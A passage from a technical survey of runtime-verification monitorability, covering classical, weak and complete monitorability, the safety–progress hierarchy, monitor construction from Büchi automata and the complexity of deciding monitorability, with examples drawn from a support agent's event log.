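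One of their examples is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Radiation must stay low until one of two things happens:

- The rover measures high radiation, and it must then eventually move to a decontamination zone.
- The rover measures medium radiation, and it must then keep inspecting tanks forever.

The monitor starts in "unknown". High radiation takes it to another "unknown" state, from which the move to decontamination leads to "satisfied". Medium radiation takes it to a state from which no verdict is reachable, and this state becomes "give up". At the start, any event other than high, medium or low radiation is a violation.

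So the monitor is useful on some runs and useless on others, depending on the rover's surroundings. Under medium radiation, the operator learns that the monitor has stopped checking the inspections, but still has to find another way to check them. For the simpler requirement that the rover inspects tank 1 infinitely often, the monitor can never reach a verdict, so it stops checking at the start. Ferrando and Cardoso agree that in such a case it is better to rewrite the requirement as one a monitor can check.

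*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) approximates a property $P$ from both sides. The smallest safety property that contains $P$ has exactly the same bad prefixes as $P$, and the largest co-safety property inside $P$ has exactly the same good prefixes. Both approximations pass the classical test, even if $P$ does not. A prefix is ugly for $P$ exactly when the monitor for the safety approximation outputs "satisfied" and the monitor for the co-safety approximation outputs "violated". The first verdict rules out any later report that $P$ is violated, and the second rules out any later report that it is satisfied.

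Here is their example with the agent's events in place of letters:

$$(approve \wedge F\,backup) \;\vee\; (ticket \wedge GF\,answer)$$

The safety approximation requires the first event to be an approval or a ticket. The co-safety approximation requires the first event to be an approval and a backup to follow eventually.

| Prefix | Safety approximation | Co-safety approximation | Combined verdict |
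|---|---|---|---|
| empty | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *approve* | satisfied | unknown | unknown, but no violation can follow |
| *approve, backup* | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| *ticket* | satisfied | violated | give up |
| *delete* | violated | violated | violated |

A sixth verdict, which does not arise in this example, is "unknown, but no satisfaction can follow". Ciccone and colleagues prove that, for any property, every prefix has a continuation that leads to "satisfied", "violated" or "give up". In tests with more than 100,000 random formulas and traces, their LTL monitors took about 0.001 milliseconds per event.

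### Verdicts that can change

Another way to weaken the guarantee is to let the monitor withdraw its verdicts. Amjad and colleagues discuss RV-LTL, a version of LTL by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. Where an ordinary monitor outputs "unknown", an RV-LTL monitor outputs "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the requirement would hold if the run stopped at that point.

For R3, this amounts to reporting whether a ticket is currently open, which is useful but doesn't show whether the agent will answer every ticket. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that must be on infinitely often and that alternates between on and off. The presumptive verdict depends only on the last observation, so it changes at every step even though the light meets the requirement.

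### The machine-checked hierarchy

In their 2026 paper, Amjad and colleagues put these definitions in order for infinite runs and checked all their proofs with Isabelle. Each class is strictly contained in the next:

$$\text{complete} \;\subset\; \text{safety or co-safety} \;\subset\; \text{obligation} \;\subset\; \text{classical} \;\subset\; \text{weak}$$

Obligation properties are the Boolean combinations of safety and co-safety properties. Requirements we have already met show that each step is strict:

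- R1 is a safety property but is not completely monitorable.
- The read-only formula $((p \vee q)\,U\,r) \vee G\,p$ is an obligation property but is neither safety nor co-safety.
- The variant of R3 with a shutdown passes the classical test but is not an obligation property.
- $GF\,backup \vee X\,approve$ is weakly but not classically monitorable.

R3 itself lies outside the whole chain.

Three of these classes differ only in how large a boundary they allow, where the boundary is the set of runs that never receive a verdict. Complete monitorability requires the boundary to be empty, classical monitorability requires it to be nowhere dense, and weak monitorability requires only that it exclude at least one run.

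Amjad and colleagues also divide weak monitorability by verdict. A property is "good monitorable" if it has a good prefix and "bad monitorable" if it has a bad one. As trivial exceptions, a property that no run meets also counts as good monitorable, and a property that every run meets also counts as bad monitorable. The first has no satisfying run for a monitor to miss, and the second has no violating run. These exceptions let Amjad and colleagues say that every safety property is bad monitorable and every co-safety property is good monitorable.

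Computer-checked proofs are valuable here because errors have survived in this literature. Aceto and colleagues found one in a frequently cited definition of monitorability, which its proponents believed to cover exactly the safety and co-safety properties. The definition requires the monitor to give different outputs for finite runs that meet a requirement and finite runs that break it. No finite run contains infinitely many successes, so none meets the requirement $GF\,success$. With no such runs to compare, the condition holds trivially, and $GF\,success$ counts as monitorable although it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

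### Runs that may end

Aceto and colleagues also allow finite runs, because a real system can deadlock or stop producing events. This changes what a monitor can guarantee. When all runs are infinite, the monitor can assume that another event will arrive. It can't assume this when runs may end, because the prefix seen so far may already be the whole run, and the monitor can't distinguish a system that has stopped from one that is slow.

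Aceto and colleagues conclude that, once a run can end before its first event, only two properties remain completely monitorable: the one that every run meets and the one that no run meets. A complete monitor must report whether the empty run meets the requirement, and it must do so before it has observed anything. Since verdicts are final, it gives the same verdict on every other run.

Suppose initialisation must occur within the first ten events. On infinite runs, a monitor can reach a verdict by the tenth event. If runs can also be finite, the system might stop after three events without initialising. That run violates the requirement, but the monitor keeps waiting for a fourth event. It can still confirm every satisfaction but no longer reports every violation.

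In an extreme case, a system can produce only one event. If its runs are always infinite, the requirement that this event repeat forever is trivially true. If the system can stop, the requirement is true only if it never does, and no finite observation can confirm or refute that, so the requirement is not even weakly monitorable. Amjad and colleagues conjecture that allowing finite runs generally shrinks the classes in their hierarchy.

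The problem disappears if every run ends and the monitor can detect the end. The monitor can then wait and evaluate any requirement on the complete run, which is how the AgentLTL tool treats "eventually" rules. An operator whose agent works in short sessions should therefore log the end of each session.

### Choosing among them

Aceto and colleagues give an example from each end of the range. If an untrusted component supplies the input to a critical one, the monitor between them should catch every violation. If monitoring is only a lightweight addition to other methods of finding bugs, a monitor that sometimes reaches a verdict may be enough. The table assumes infinite runs.

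| Definition | Promise | Largest class covered | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | The monitor reaches a correct verdict on every run | Properties that are both safety and co-safety | The user needs an answer either way, and the requirement has a limit on the number of events |
| Violation-monitorable | The monitor reports every violation | Safety properties | A missed violation would be costly |
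| The older view of Kim and colleagues | A program reports every violation | Safety properties with recursively enumerable bad prefixes | The requirement is too complex for a finite-state monitor |
| Satisfaction-monitorable | The monitor confirms every satisfaction | Co-safety properties | Another step has to wait for confirmation, such as an update that needs a backup first |
| Classical | A verdict always remains possible | Properties without ugly prefixes | Some missed violations are acceptable, but a permanently stuck monitor is not |
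| Weak | At least one prefix leads to a verdict | Properties with a good or bad prefix | Any bug found is a gain, and the monitor can give up when it gets stuck |
| Sound only | No verdict is wrong | All properties | Never on its own |

When comparing papers, it helps to check what "strong" means in each, because a requirement can be strongly monitorable under one definition and not under another. The requirement that $a$ eventually occurs is strongly monitorable in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, where "strong" refers to the classical condition. Amjad and colleagues use "strong" to mean complete monitorability, and the requirement fails that condition because a run without $a$ never gets a verdict. Both papers use "weak" in the same way.

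The term "partial" is also ambiguous. Aceto and colleagues call a property partially monitorable if a monitor can report all its violations or all its satisfactions, which is a stricter condition than classical monitorability. Ferrando and Cardoso's partial monitors are meant for properties that are not classically monitorable.

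## Judging a requirement by its place in the safety–progress hierarchy

After choosing a guarantee, an operator needs to check whether the requirement meets it. For the classical test, the operator can often tell from the requirement's form, without using any software. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal properties into six classes, which form the safety–progress hierarchy. Every property in the three lower classes passes the classical test, but only some in the three upper classes do.

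### Six classes

Each of the four basic classes is defined using a check on the prefix, such as "no ticket is open". The check concerns only the past and the present, so a monitor can carry it out after every event. A property's class depends on how often the check must succeed over the whole run. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) explain in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* that it must succeed every time for safety, at least once for guarantee (Manna and Pnueli's word for co-safety), infinitely often for response, and every time from some point on for persistence.

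The other two classes are obligation properties, which are Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, and reactivity properties, which are Boolean combinations of response and persistence properties. In the table, $p$ and $q$ stand for checks.

| Class | Shape | Example for the support agent | Classical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | $G\,p$ | R1: every deletion comes after an approval | passes |
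| Guarantee | $F\,p$ | R2: the agent eventually writes a backup | passes |
| Obligation | $G\,p \vee F\,q$, or several of these joined by "and" | The agent never deletes a file, or it eventually writes a backup | passes |
| Response | $GF\,p$ | R3: the agent eventually answers every ticket | depends |
| Persistence | $FG\,p$ | From some point on, the agent deletes nothing | depends |
| Reactivity | $GF\,p \vee FG\,q$, or several of these joined by "and" | If tickets keep coming forever, so do answers | depends |

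R3, $G(ticket \to F\,answer)$, is a response property. Its formula begins with "always", as a safety formula often does, but the part after $G$ refers to the future, so it is not a check on the prefix. To classify R3, we restate it with the check "no ticket is open". This check succeeds infinitely often if the agent answers every ticket, but if one ticket stays open forever, the check fails from the time it opens.

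The classes are nested. "Every deletion so far came after an approval" is also a check on the prefix, and R1 holds exactly when this check succeeds infinitely often. R1 is therefore both a safety property and a response property. By similar reasoning, every obligation property is both a response and a persistence property. Falcone and colleagues call a property "pure" if it belongs to a class but to none of the classes below it. Reactivity, the top class, contains every property LTL can express.

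### Why obligation properties pass

The closure rules described earlier already imply that every obligation property passes the classical test. We can also find the verdict directly. Take a requirement of the form $G\,p \vee F\,q$ and any prefix:

- If some continuation makes $q$ succeed, that continuation makes the prefix good.
- If no continuation can make $q$ succeed, only $G\,p$ matters. Either $p$ can still fail, which makes the prefix bad, or it has already failed and the prefix is bad now, or it can never fail and the prefix is good.

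If an obligation property joins several such requirements with "and", we settle them one after another, as we did for R1 and R2.

For "the agent never deletes a file, or it eventually writes a backup", a backup always settles the matter.

### Above obligation, the class does not decide

However, a property can pass the classical test without being an obligation property, as the variant of R3 with a shutdown does. Amjad and colleagues use the same construction for any property $X$ that is not an obligation property. They add a new event $c$ and require that "$X$ holds, or $c$ occurs".

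The new requirement is not an obligation property. If it were, then combining it with the safety property "event $c$ never occurs" would also give an obligation property. But the runs that meet both are exactly the runs of $X$, which is not an obligation property.

Response therefore contains both kinds of property. R3 fails the test, and R3 with the shutdown passes. Persistence does too:

$$FG\,\neg delete \qquad\text{fails, but}\qquad FG\,\neg delete \;\vee\; F\,shutdown \qquad\text{passes.}$$

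Reactivity contains both classes, so it is mixed as well.

Falcone and colleagues give a more natural example of a response property that passes. Every request must eventually be acknowledged, and no second request may arrive while one is waiting. Adding two requests in a row to any prefix makes it bad, so a verdict always remains possible. As with "never delete a file, and eventually answer every ticket", the monitor checks only the safety part.

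Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier wrongly concluded in their 2009 paper, *Runtime Verification of Safety-Progress Properties*, that the classically monitorable properties were exactly the obligation properties. In the 2010 version, they proved only that every obligation property is monitorable, and used the request example to show that the monitorable class is larger.

### Falcone and colleagues' alternative definition

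They also proposed a different definition because they were dissatisfied with what a classical monitor reports about obligation properties. Under the requirement "never delete, or eventually write a backup", a run that stopped after *ticket, answer* would meet the requirement and one that stopped after *ticket, delete* would break it, but a classical monitor outputs "unknown" in both cases.

Under the alternative definition, a property comes with a rule for which finite runs meet it. The property is monitorable with a given set of verdicts if no finite run that meets it ever gets the same verdict as one that breaks it. Falcone and colleagues state these results:

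| Available verdicts | Monitorable properties |
|---|---|
| violated, unknown | safety |
| satisfied, unknown | guarantee |
| satisfied, violated, unknown | safety and guarantee |
| satisfied, violated, currently true, currently false | reactivity, and so everything in LTL |

This definition concerns whether the monitor's output reflects the current situation, rather than whether the output can ever become final, as in the classical definition. With four verdicts like those of RV-LTL, R3 counts as monitorable, so the definition no longer separates R3 from R1.

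This is also the definition in which Aceto and colleagues found the error described earlier. Their example pairs $GF\,success$ with a rule under which no finite run meets it. Falcone and colleagues' own method of building response properties would avoid the problem, because it counts a finite run that ends in a success as meeting the requirement. But their definition allows any pairing of finite and infinite runs, so the result as stated for three verdicts is false.

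### Which verdict to expect

The hierarchy does not show which verdict a monitor can give. Compare these two obligation properties:

$$G\,\neg delete \wedge F\,backup \qquad\qquad G\,\neg delete \vee F\,backup$$

Both versions pass the classical test. The "and" version has the same form as the failure-and-success requirement, so its monitor can report only violations. The monitor for the "or" version can report only satisfactions, because a backup could always follow, so it can't serve an operator who wants an alarm when the requirement is violated.

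Peled and Havelund addressed this in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, and Havelund and Peled (2023) developed the scheme further in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*. For violations, their labels "all", "some" and "none", introduced earlier, become "always", "sometimes" and "never" finitely refutable. For satisfactions, they become "always", "sometimes" and "never" finitely satisfiable. Pairing the two sets of labels gives nine combinations, shown here with the agent's requirements.

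| | Always satisfiable | Sometimes satisfiable | Never satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refutable | $X\,approve$ | R1 | $G\,\neg delete$ |
| Sometimes refutable | $\neg delete\;U\;approve$ | $((p \vee q)\,U\,r) \vee G\,p$ | $G\,\neg delete \wedge F\,backup$ |
| Never refutable | R2 | $G\,\neg delete \vee F\,backup$ | R3 |

The top row contains the safety properties, the left column the guarantee properties, and the bottom row the liveness properties. The right column contains their complements, which Havelund and Peled call "morbidity" properties. They call the middle cell "quaestio", Latin for "question".

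Some of the guarantees discussed earlier can be read straight from the table. The completely monitorable properties are those in the top left cell, and the weakly monitorable ones are those outside the bottom right cell. Classical monitorability is less tidy. Everything in the top row or left column passes the classical test, and everything in the bottom right cell fails. The other three cells are mixed. Their examples in the table all pass, but each cell also contains a property that fails:

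- Sometimes refutable, sometimes satisfiable: $(approve \wedge F\,backup) \vee (ticket \wedge GF\,answer)$
- Sometimes refutable, never satisfiable: $ticket \wedge X\,GF\,backup$
- Never refutable, sometimes satisfiable: $GF\,backup \vee X\,approve$

Havelund and Peled give a different example of a property that fails for the last of these cells, $(\neg p\;U\;F(p \wedge X\,\neg p)) \vee GF\,p$. As printed, the property passes, because extending any prefix with an event with $p$ and then an event without $p$ produces a good prefix.

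The labels describe what is possible before the first event, and the possibilities can shrink as the run continues. For "never delete, or eventually write a backup", after a deletion, only a backup can satisfy the requirement. It then behaves like R2, and the monitor will report every satisfaction.

Havelund and Peled use "weakly monitorable" more narrowly than most of the papers discussed so far. They apply it only to properties that can produce a verdict but fail the classical test.

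### How often practical requirements fail

Papers on monitoring sometimes state that 44% of formulas fail the classical test. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018), for example, attributes this figure to Bauer and colleagues. It comes from the experiment with 97 formulas described earlier.

The formulas came from a survey by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, who collected specifications of concurrent and reactive systems to find common patterns. When Bauer and colleagues used the online collection, it held 447 temporal logic specifications, 108 of them labelled as LTL. They discarded 11 of these that were incomplete or belonged to another logic, which left the 97. The 43 that failed are 44.3% of the 97. Elsewhere in the paper they give the number as 44, which would be 45.4%.

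Mascle and colleagues reran the formulas with their own software and Bauer's. The two programs disagreed on one formula, for which Bauer's produced a monitor with one state and theirs produced one with eight. They excluded this formula, which hardly affects the percentage, and report the same 43 out of 97.

The choice of formulas matters more. The 97 make up about a fifth of the survey and were written to specify designs, not to monitor running systems. Someone writing rules for a monitor may avoid requirements like R3 from the start. The figure therefore shows that ordinary specifications often fail, but it is a poor estimate of how many of an operator's own rules will fail.

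Mascle and colleagues also report that all 97 formulas become monitorable in robust LTL, a variant with five truth values. For $G\,p$, these values record whether $p$ holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once or never. A formula is monitorable in this variant if, after every prefix, the monitor can still settle at least one distinction between these values.

This result is weak for R3. The monitor can establish that at least one event was either not a ticket or had an answer after it, but a single backup is enough to establish this, and it doesn't show whether the agent will answer every ticket. The variant is more helpful for a requirement such as "the drone is always stable". If the drone wobbles at take-off and then steadies, an ordinary monitor reports a violation and stops, while the robust monitor also reports that the drone was stable at least once.

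### Classifying a requirement by hand

1. Make sure that the requirement concerns a single run. R6 compares runs and R7 concerns what the operator could do, so the hierarchy does not apply to them directly.
2. Split the requirement wherever it says "and", and classify each part separately. If every part passes the classical test, so does the whole.
3. Restate each part using checks on the past and present. If the checks only have to succeed "always" or "at least once", the part is an obligation property and passes.
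4. If "infinitely often" or "from some point on" remains, ask whether changing a finite beginning can ever change the answer. If it cannot, and some runs meet the requirement while others break it, the part fails.
5. Otherwise, look for a sequence of events that settles the part whatever happened before, such as a shutdown. If there is one, the part passes. If none is obvious, use an algorithm.
6. For each part that passes, find its cell in the table of nine to see whether the monitor can give the verdict you need.

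A liveness property can be monitorable, as R2 shows, although "liveness" is often taken to mean "not monitorable". Liveness is also not one of the six classes. $F\,backup$, $GF\,backup$ and $FG\,\neg delete$ are all liveness properties, but they belong to the guarantee, response and persistence classes respectively.

Being a response property also does not determine whether a requirement is monitorable, since some response properties are monitorable and every safety property is technically a response property.

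The operators in a formula can also suggest the wrong class, because the class depends on the set of runs that satisfy the formula, not on how it is written. The formula $GF\,backup \vee FG\,\neg backup$ has the form of a reactivity property, but every run satisfies it, so a monitor can report "satisfied" before the first event. In $G(\neg delete \vee F\,false)$, the "eventually" part can never be true, so the formula is equivalent to $G\,\neg delete$, which is a safety property.

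## Deciding monitorability by algorithm, and what it costs

If the form of a requirement does not settle whether it passes the classical test, an algorithm can, provided the requirement is omega-regular. The usual method builds the requirement's monitor and checks whether the monitor can reach a state where no verdict will ever be possible. For other requirements, there may be no algorithm. *Time for Timed Monitorability* proves that none exists for deadlines written as nondeterministic timed automata, and none exists for some languages that express requirements about data values.

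### Building the monitor

The construction comes from Bauer and colleagues, and Bauer describes the final check. For a formula $\varphi$, the steps are:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for $\varphi$ and another for $\neg\varphi$.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which the automaton can accept at least one infinite run. A state qualifies if it can reach an accepting state that lies on a cycle.
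3. Make each automaton deterministic, so that it has exactly one move at every event. The deterministic version keeps track of the set of all states the original could be in after the events so far.
4. Run the two deterministic automata side by side. Each state of the combined machine, called the product, is a pair of sets.
5. Label each pair. If the set for $\varphi$ contains no marked state, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the label is "violated". If the set for $\neg\varphi$ contains no marked state, no continuation can break it, so the label is "satisfied". Otherwise the label is "unknown".
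6. Search for a trap, which is an "unknown" state that the monitor can reach from its start and from which no path leads to a conclusive state.

The requirement passes the classical test exactly when there is no trap, because the prefixes that lead to a trap are the ugly ones.

### A worked example

Take the ticket-and-backups formula used earlier, which adapts Bauer's $a \wedge X\,GF\,b$:

$$ticket \;\wedge\; X\,GF\,backup$$

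The automaton for this formula needs three states: "start", "waiting" and the accepting state, "just backed up". A ticket takes it from "start" to "waiting", and it has no transition for any other first event. After the ticket, each backup takes it to "just backed up" and every other event takes it to "waiting". All three states are marked because the automaton can still accept a run from each.

The negation is true if the first event is not a ticket or if backups eventually stop. Its automaton has four states. From the initial state, it moves to "already broken" if the first event is not a ticket, and there it accepts whatever follows. If the first event is a ticket, it moves to "backups may continue". At any later event it can stay there, or guess that no backup will come after this event and move to "no more backups". If the guess is wrong, it has no move when the next backup comes. "Already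 broken" and "no more backups" are accepting, and all four states are marked.

The product has five states:

| Prefix | Possible states, formula | Possible states, negation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | start | start | unknown |
| first event is not a ticket | none | already broken | violated |
| *ticket* | waiting | backups may continue | unknown |
| *ticket* and more events, the last not a backup | waiting | backups may continue, no more backups | unknown |
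| *ticket* and more events, the last a backup | just backed up | backups may continue, no more backups | unknown |

The last three states lead only to one another, so each is a trap. They also produce the same output forever, so standard minimisation merges them into one. The finished monitor has three states: the start, "violated" and the trap. The formula fails the classical test because the monitor can reach the trap. It is weakly monitorable because the monitor can also go from the start to "violated".

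### Where the cost comes from

The number of states can grow exponentially at two points. A Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it comes from, and an automaton with $n$ states has $2^n$ sets of states for the deterministic version to track. A formula of length $m$ may therefore lead to something like

$$2^{2^m} \text{ states}$$

For $m = 5$ this is about 4 billion, and for $m = 10$ it has 309 digits. The construction needs doubly exponential memory in the worst case. No construction can avoid this for every formula, because the doubly exponential bound on the size of LTL monitors is tight, as Mascle and colleagues note.

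Most formulas produce monitors far smaller than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues report that almost all the monitors for the 97 formulas from the specification survey had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

If the requirement is already a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with $n$ states, the procedure above first has to build an automaton for its complement, which can be exponentially larger. Diekert and colleagues avoid this step. They remove every state from which the automaton can accept nothing, then track the set $P$ of states it could be in after the prefix. The prefix is bad if $P$ is empty, and good if the automaton accepts every run when started from $P$. Since $P$ determines both verdicts, a monitorable property has a monitor with at most $2^n$ states. Labelling the monitor's states with verdicts is still hard, because it requires checking whether an automaton accepts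 every run.

### The cost of deciding

Constructing a monitor is one way to decide whether a requirement is monitorable, but other algorithms need less memory. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, and EXPSPACE is the class it can solve using exponential memory. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

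| Requirement given as | Classical test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Finished monitor | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Deterministic Büchi automaton | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE-complete |

A deterministic automaton is in exactly one state after any prefix. The prefix is good if the automaton accepts every run from that state, and bad if it accepts none. If the automaton always has a move, it rejects a run exactly when the run eventually stays among non-accepting states. It therefore accepts every run from a state unless that state can reach a cycle of non-accepting states, which is easy to check. Bauer proves the polynomial bound with a similar argument.

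The two-state automaton for R3, for example, accepts some runs and rejects others from each of its states. Neither state is conclusive, so R3 fails.

Some omega-regular properties, such as $FG\,\neg delete$, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, but the complement of this one, $GF\,delete$, does. A property and its complement have the same ugly prefixes, so we can run the test on the complement instead.

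**Nondeterministic automata.** An algorithm with polynomial memory cannot store a whole monitor with $2^n$ states, but it can store one set of states in $n$ bits. The algorithm by Diekert and colleagues goes through the reachable sets one at a time, discarding each after checking it. For each set, it looks for a further set that is reachable from it and from which the automaton accepts either nothing or everything. Checking whether the automaton accepts everything also takes only polynomial memory.

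To show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, Diekert and colleagues start from the universality problem, which asks whether an ordinary finite automaton $A$ accepts every finite sequence of events. This problem is known to be PSPACE-complete. We can assume that $A$ always has a move, if necessary by adding a state that never accepts. They add a new event, *end*, and three states to make a Büchi automaton $B$ that works as follows:

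- If $A$ accepts the sequence before the first *end*, then $B$ accepts the run whatever happens next.
- If $A$ does not accept that sequence, then $B$ accepts the run only if *end* keeps occurring forever.

If $A$ accepts every sequence, any prefix becomes good once *end* occurs, so $B$'s property is classically monitorable. If $A$ does not accept some sequence $s$, then the prefix $s$ followed by *end* is ugly, because the verdict depends on whether *end* occurs infinitely often. Deciding whether $B$'s property is monitorable therefore also decides whether $A$ is universal.

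### The disputed bound for LTL

In 2010, Bauer announced that the classical test is PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas too, which would make it no harder than deciding whether a formula expresses a safety property. Five years later, Diekert and colleagues stated only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE. They obtained the upper bound by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, which may be exponentially larger, and running the algorithm for automata on it.

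Bauer's algorithm uses a tableau, a graph in which each node is a set of subformulas assumed true at that point in the run. He argues that $\varphi$ is non-monitorable exactly when some prefix leads to a node for $\varphi$ and a node for $\neg\varphi$ that both express liveness properties. This matches the idea of an ugly prefix, after which neither satisfaction nor violation can ever be ruled out. The algorithm guesses such a prefix one event at a time and checks both nodes for liveness. This check relies on a result by Ulrich Ultes-Nitsche and Pierre Wolper that deciding liveness for LTL takes only polynomial memory.

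That result is wrong. Diekert and colleagues prove that deciding LTL liveness is EXPSPACE-complete, as Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi did independently. Since EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, no algorithm can decide liveness for all LTL formulas using only polynomial memory. Bauer's proof fails at this step, although its conclusion could still be true. Diekert and colleagues do not discuss his proof, but they thank him for telling them in 2012 that the published proofs about liveness were unconvincing.

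The tableau argument appears to have another gap. Each node fixes whether every subformula is true or false. Suppose we write "infinitely many backups" in a roundabout way:

$$(X\,backup \wedge GF\,backup) \;\vee\; (\neg X\,backup \wedge GF\,backup)$$

Every prefix is ugly for this formula. But each node fixes whether the next event is a backup, so no single node expresses a liveness property, and the algorithm would find no ugly prefix. To find one, it would have to consider together all the nodes that a prefix can lead to, and there may be exponentially many.

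Bauer's proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard also needs repair. He translates the question of whether a formula $\varphi$ is satisfiable into the question of whether the following formula is monitorable, where $a'$ is a new proposition:

$$G\,a \;\vee\; GF(a' \wedge \varphi)$$

If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, only $G\,a$ remains, and the formula passes. It can also pass when $\varphi$ is satisfiable, although Bauer claims that it always fails in that case. For example, $\varphi = p \wedge XG\,\neg p$ means "$p$ now and never again". A run can satisfy this once but not infinitely often, so again only $G\,a$ remains and the formula passes.

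The lower bound still holds, because deciding whether any finite sequence satisfies a given LTL formula $\varphi$ is also PSPACE-complete, and this problem can be reduced to deciding monitorability. The reduction uses the requirement that the events before the first *end* satisfy $\varphi$, that *end* occurs, and that backups occur infinitely often. If some sequence satisfies $\varphi$, then that sequence followed by *end* is an ugly prefix, so the requirement is not monitorable. If none does, no run can meet the requirement, so every prefix is bad and the requirement is monitorable.

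The proof that liveness is hard to decide does not carry over to monitorability. Diekert and colleagues turn a Turing machine with exponentially large memory into a short formula. If a run begins with a supposed record of the machine accepting its input, the formula requires the rest of the run to identify a mistake in that record. The events that occur infinitely often must give the mistake's position in binary. A record can be continued in this way exactly when it is faulty, so the formula expresses a liveness property if and only if the machine does not accept.

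Under the classical test, however, a faulty record can be an ugly prefix, because whether the run satisfies the formula depends on what happens infinitely often. The formula therefore fails the test even when the machine does not accept, so the test cannot be used to determine whether the machine accepts.

Diekert and colleagues also suggest that deciding monitorability may be easier than building a monitor. If a run must begin with a particular sequence of 1,000 events, the smallest monitor has 1,002 states. But a very small automaton is enough to show that the requirement's boundary is empty, since every run receives a verdict by the thousandth event.

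Bollig gives the same two bounds as Diekert and colleagues, so the question was still open as of April 2026. The gap matters more to theorists than to an operator with a short formula, but the lower bound matters in practice. Unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time, no quick check of a formula's shape always gives the right answer, so the checklist for classifying requirements by hand cannot be made complete.

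### Deciding weak monitorability

*Time for Timed Monitorability* credits Chen, Wu and colleagues' *Deciding weak monitorability for runtime verification* (2018) with an early definition of weak monitorability. In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020), Chen, Chen and colleagues decide weak monitorability by building the monitor and checking whether its start state can reach a conclusive state. The check is quick, but building the monitor can take doubly exponential memory.

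To decide weak monitorability, the set-by-set algorithm only has to find one reachable set of states from which the automaton accepts either nothing or everything. This takes polynomial memory for a Büchi automaton and at most exponential memory for an LTL formula.

For LTL, a short argument from the liveness result shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Take any formula $\varphi$ and a proposition $c$ that it does not mention, and consider

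$$\varphi \;\wedge\; GF\,c$$

This formula has no good prefix, because $c$ could be false from now on. Its bad prefixes are exactly those of $\varphi$, because any continuation that satisfies $\varphi$ could also have $c$ true throughout. The formula is therefore weakly monitorable exactly when $\varphi$ has a bad prefix, that is, when $\varphi$ does not express a liveness property. An algorithm for weak monitorability would also decide liveness, so deciding weak monitorability is EXPSPACE-complete. The same construction shows that this problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic Büchi automata, where deciding liveness is PSPACE-complete.

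The complexity of the classical test for LTL remains open, although that of the weak test is settled. The construction does not settle the classical test because $\varphi \wedge GF\,c$ fails that test if any prefix makes $\varphi$ impossible to violate, whether or not $\varphi$ itself is a liveness property.

### Tools and signs of a wrong formula

Bauer released his implementation, LTL3 tools, under an open-source licence. It builds the monitor, but the user has to check it for a trap. Mascle and colleagues' program, rLTL-mon, builds monitors for robust LTL.

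Chen and colleagues wrote a tool called Monic that also performs the test. For each "unknown" state, it determines whether the monitor can still reach "satisfied", "violated", both or neither. On an ordinary laptop with 4 GB of memory, it classified the 97 formulas as follows:

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Passes, only violations can be reported | 40 |
| Passes, only satisfactions can be reported | 6 |
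| Passes, both can be reported | 9 |
| Fails | 42 |

That is one fewer failure than Bauer and colleagues counted because, according to Monic, the monitor for one of their failing formulas can report violations. Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier classification relied on people inspecting the monitors, and they defend their own result by manually inspecting that formula's monitor.

Knowing which verdicts are possible saves work. Developers often attach a handler to each verdict, which is code that runs when the monitor reports that verdict. A handler for an impossible verdict will never run. Some systems also create a separate monitor for every combination of values, such as each pair of a component and an event it has registered for. If the only handler is for violations, the system can delete a monitor as soon as it can no longer report a violation, even if it could still report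 satisfaction.

The result can also reveal a mistake in the formula. Chen and colleagues compare two formulas about a component that registers for notifications:

$$register \to (\neg unregister\;U\;notify) \qquad\qquad G\big(register \to (\neg unregister\;U\;notify)\big)$$

If the component registers at the first event, the left formula requires a notification before it unregisters. The right formula requires this after every registration. Both pass the classical test, so a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish them. But the monitor for the left formula can report both verdicts, while the monitor for the right formula can report only violations, because another registration could always follow. A developer who expected both verdicts would then know to look for an unintended $G$.

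Several other results are good reasons to reread a formula:

- The monitor has a single state labelled "satisfied" or "violated". The formula is true of every run or of none, so it does not restrict the system in any useful way.
- The monitor has a single state labelled "unknown". The formula may be a faithful version of a requirement like R3, but its author may have meant to include a deadline.
- Every path to a verdict depends on an event that has little to do with the requirement, like the shutdown added to R3 earlier.

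To check for the last problem, we can remove the suspicious event from the list of possible events and rerun the test. If the requirement now fails the test, it passed before only because of that event, and the operator needs to know whether the system can ever produce it.

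## Using knowledge of the system, and allowing for hidden or lost events

Removing *shutdown* from the list of possible events assumes that nobody will ever shut the agent down. The classical test makes no such assumptions, since it lets any event follow any other, but it does assume that the monitor receives every event exactly as it happened. In practice, an operator usually knows something about what the system can do and often sees only some of its events.

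### Monitorability under an assumption

An assumption is a set $A$ of runs that contains every run the system can produce. It might come from a model of the system, from facts about its surroundings, or from another monitor. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) adapts the classical test by ignoring all runs outside $A$. A prefix is good under $A$ if all its continuations in $A$ meet the requirement, and bad under $A$ if they all break it. A requirement is monitorable under $A$ if every prefix of a run in $A$ can be extended, within $A$, to a finite prefix that is good or bad under $A$.

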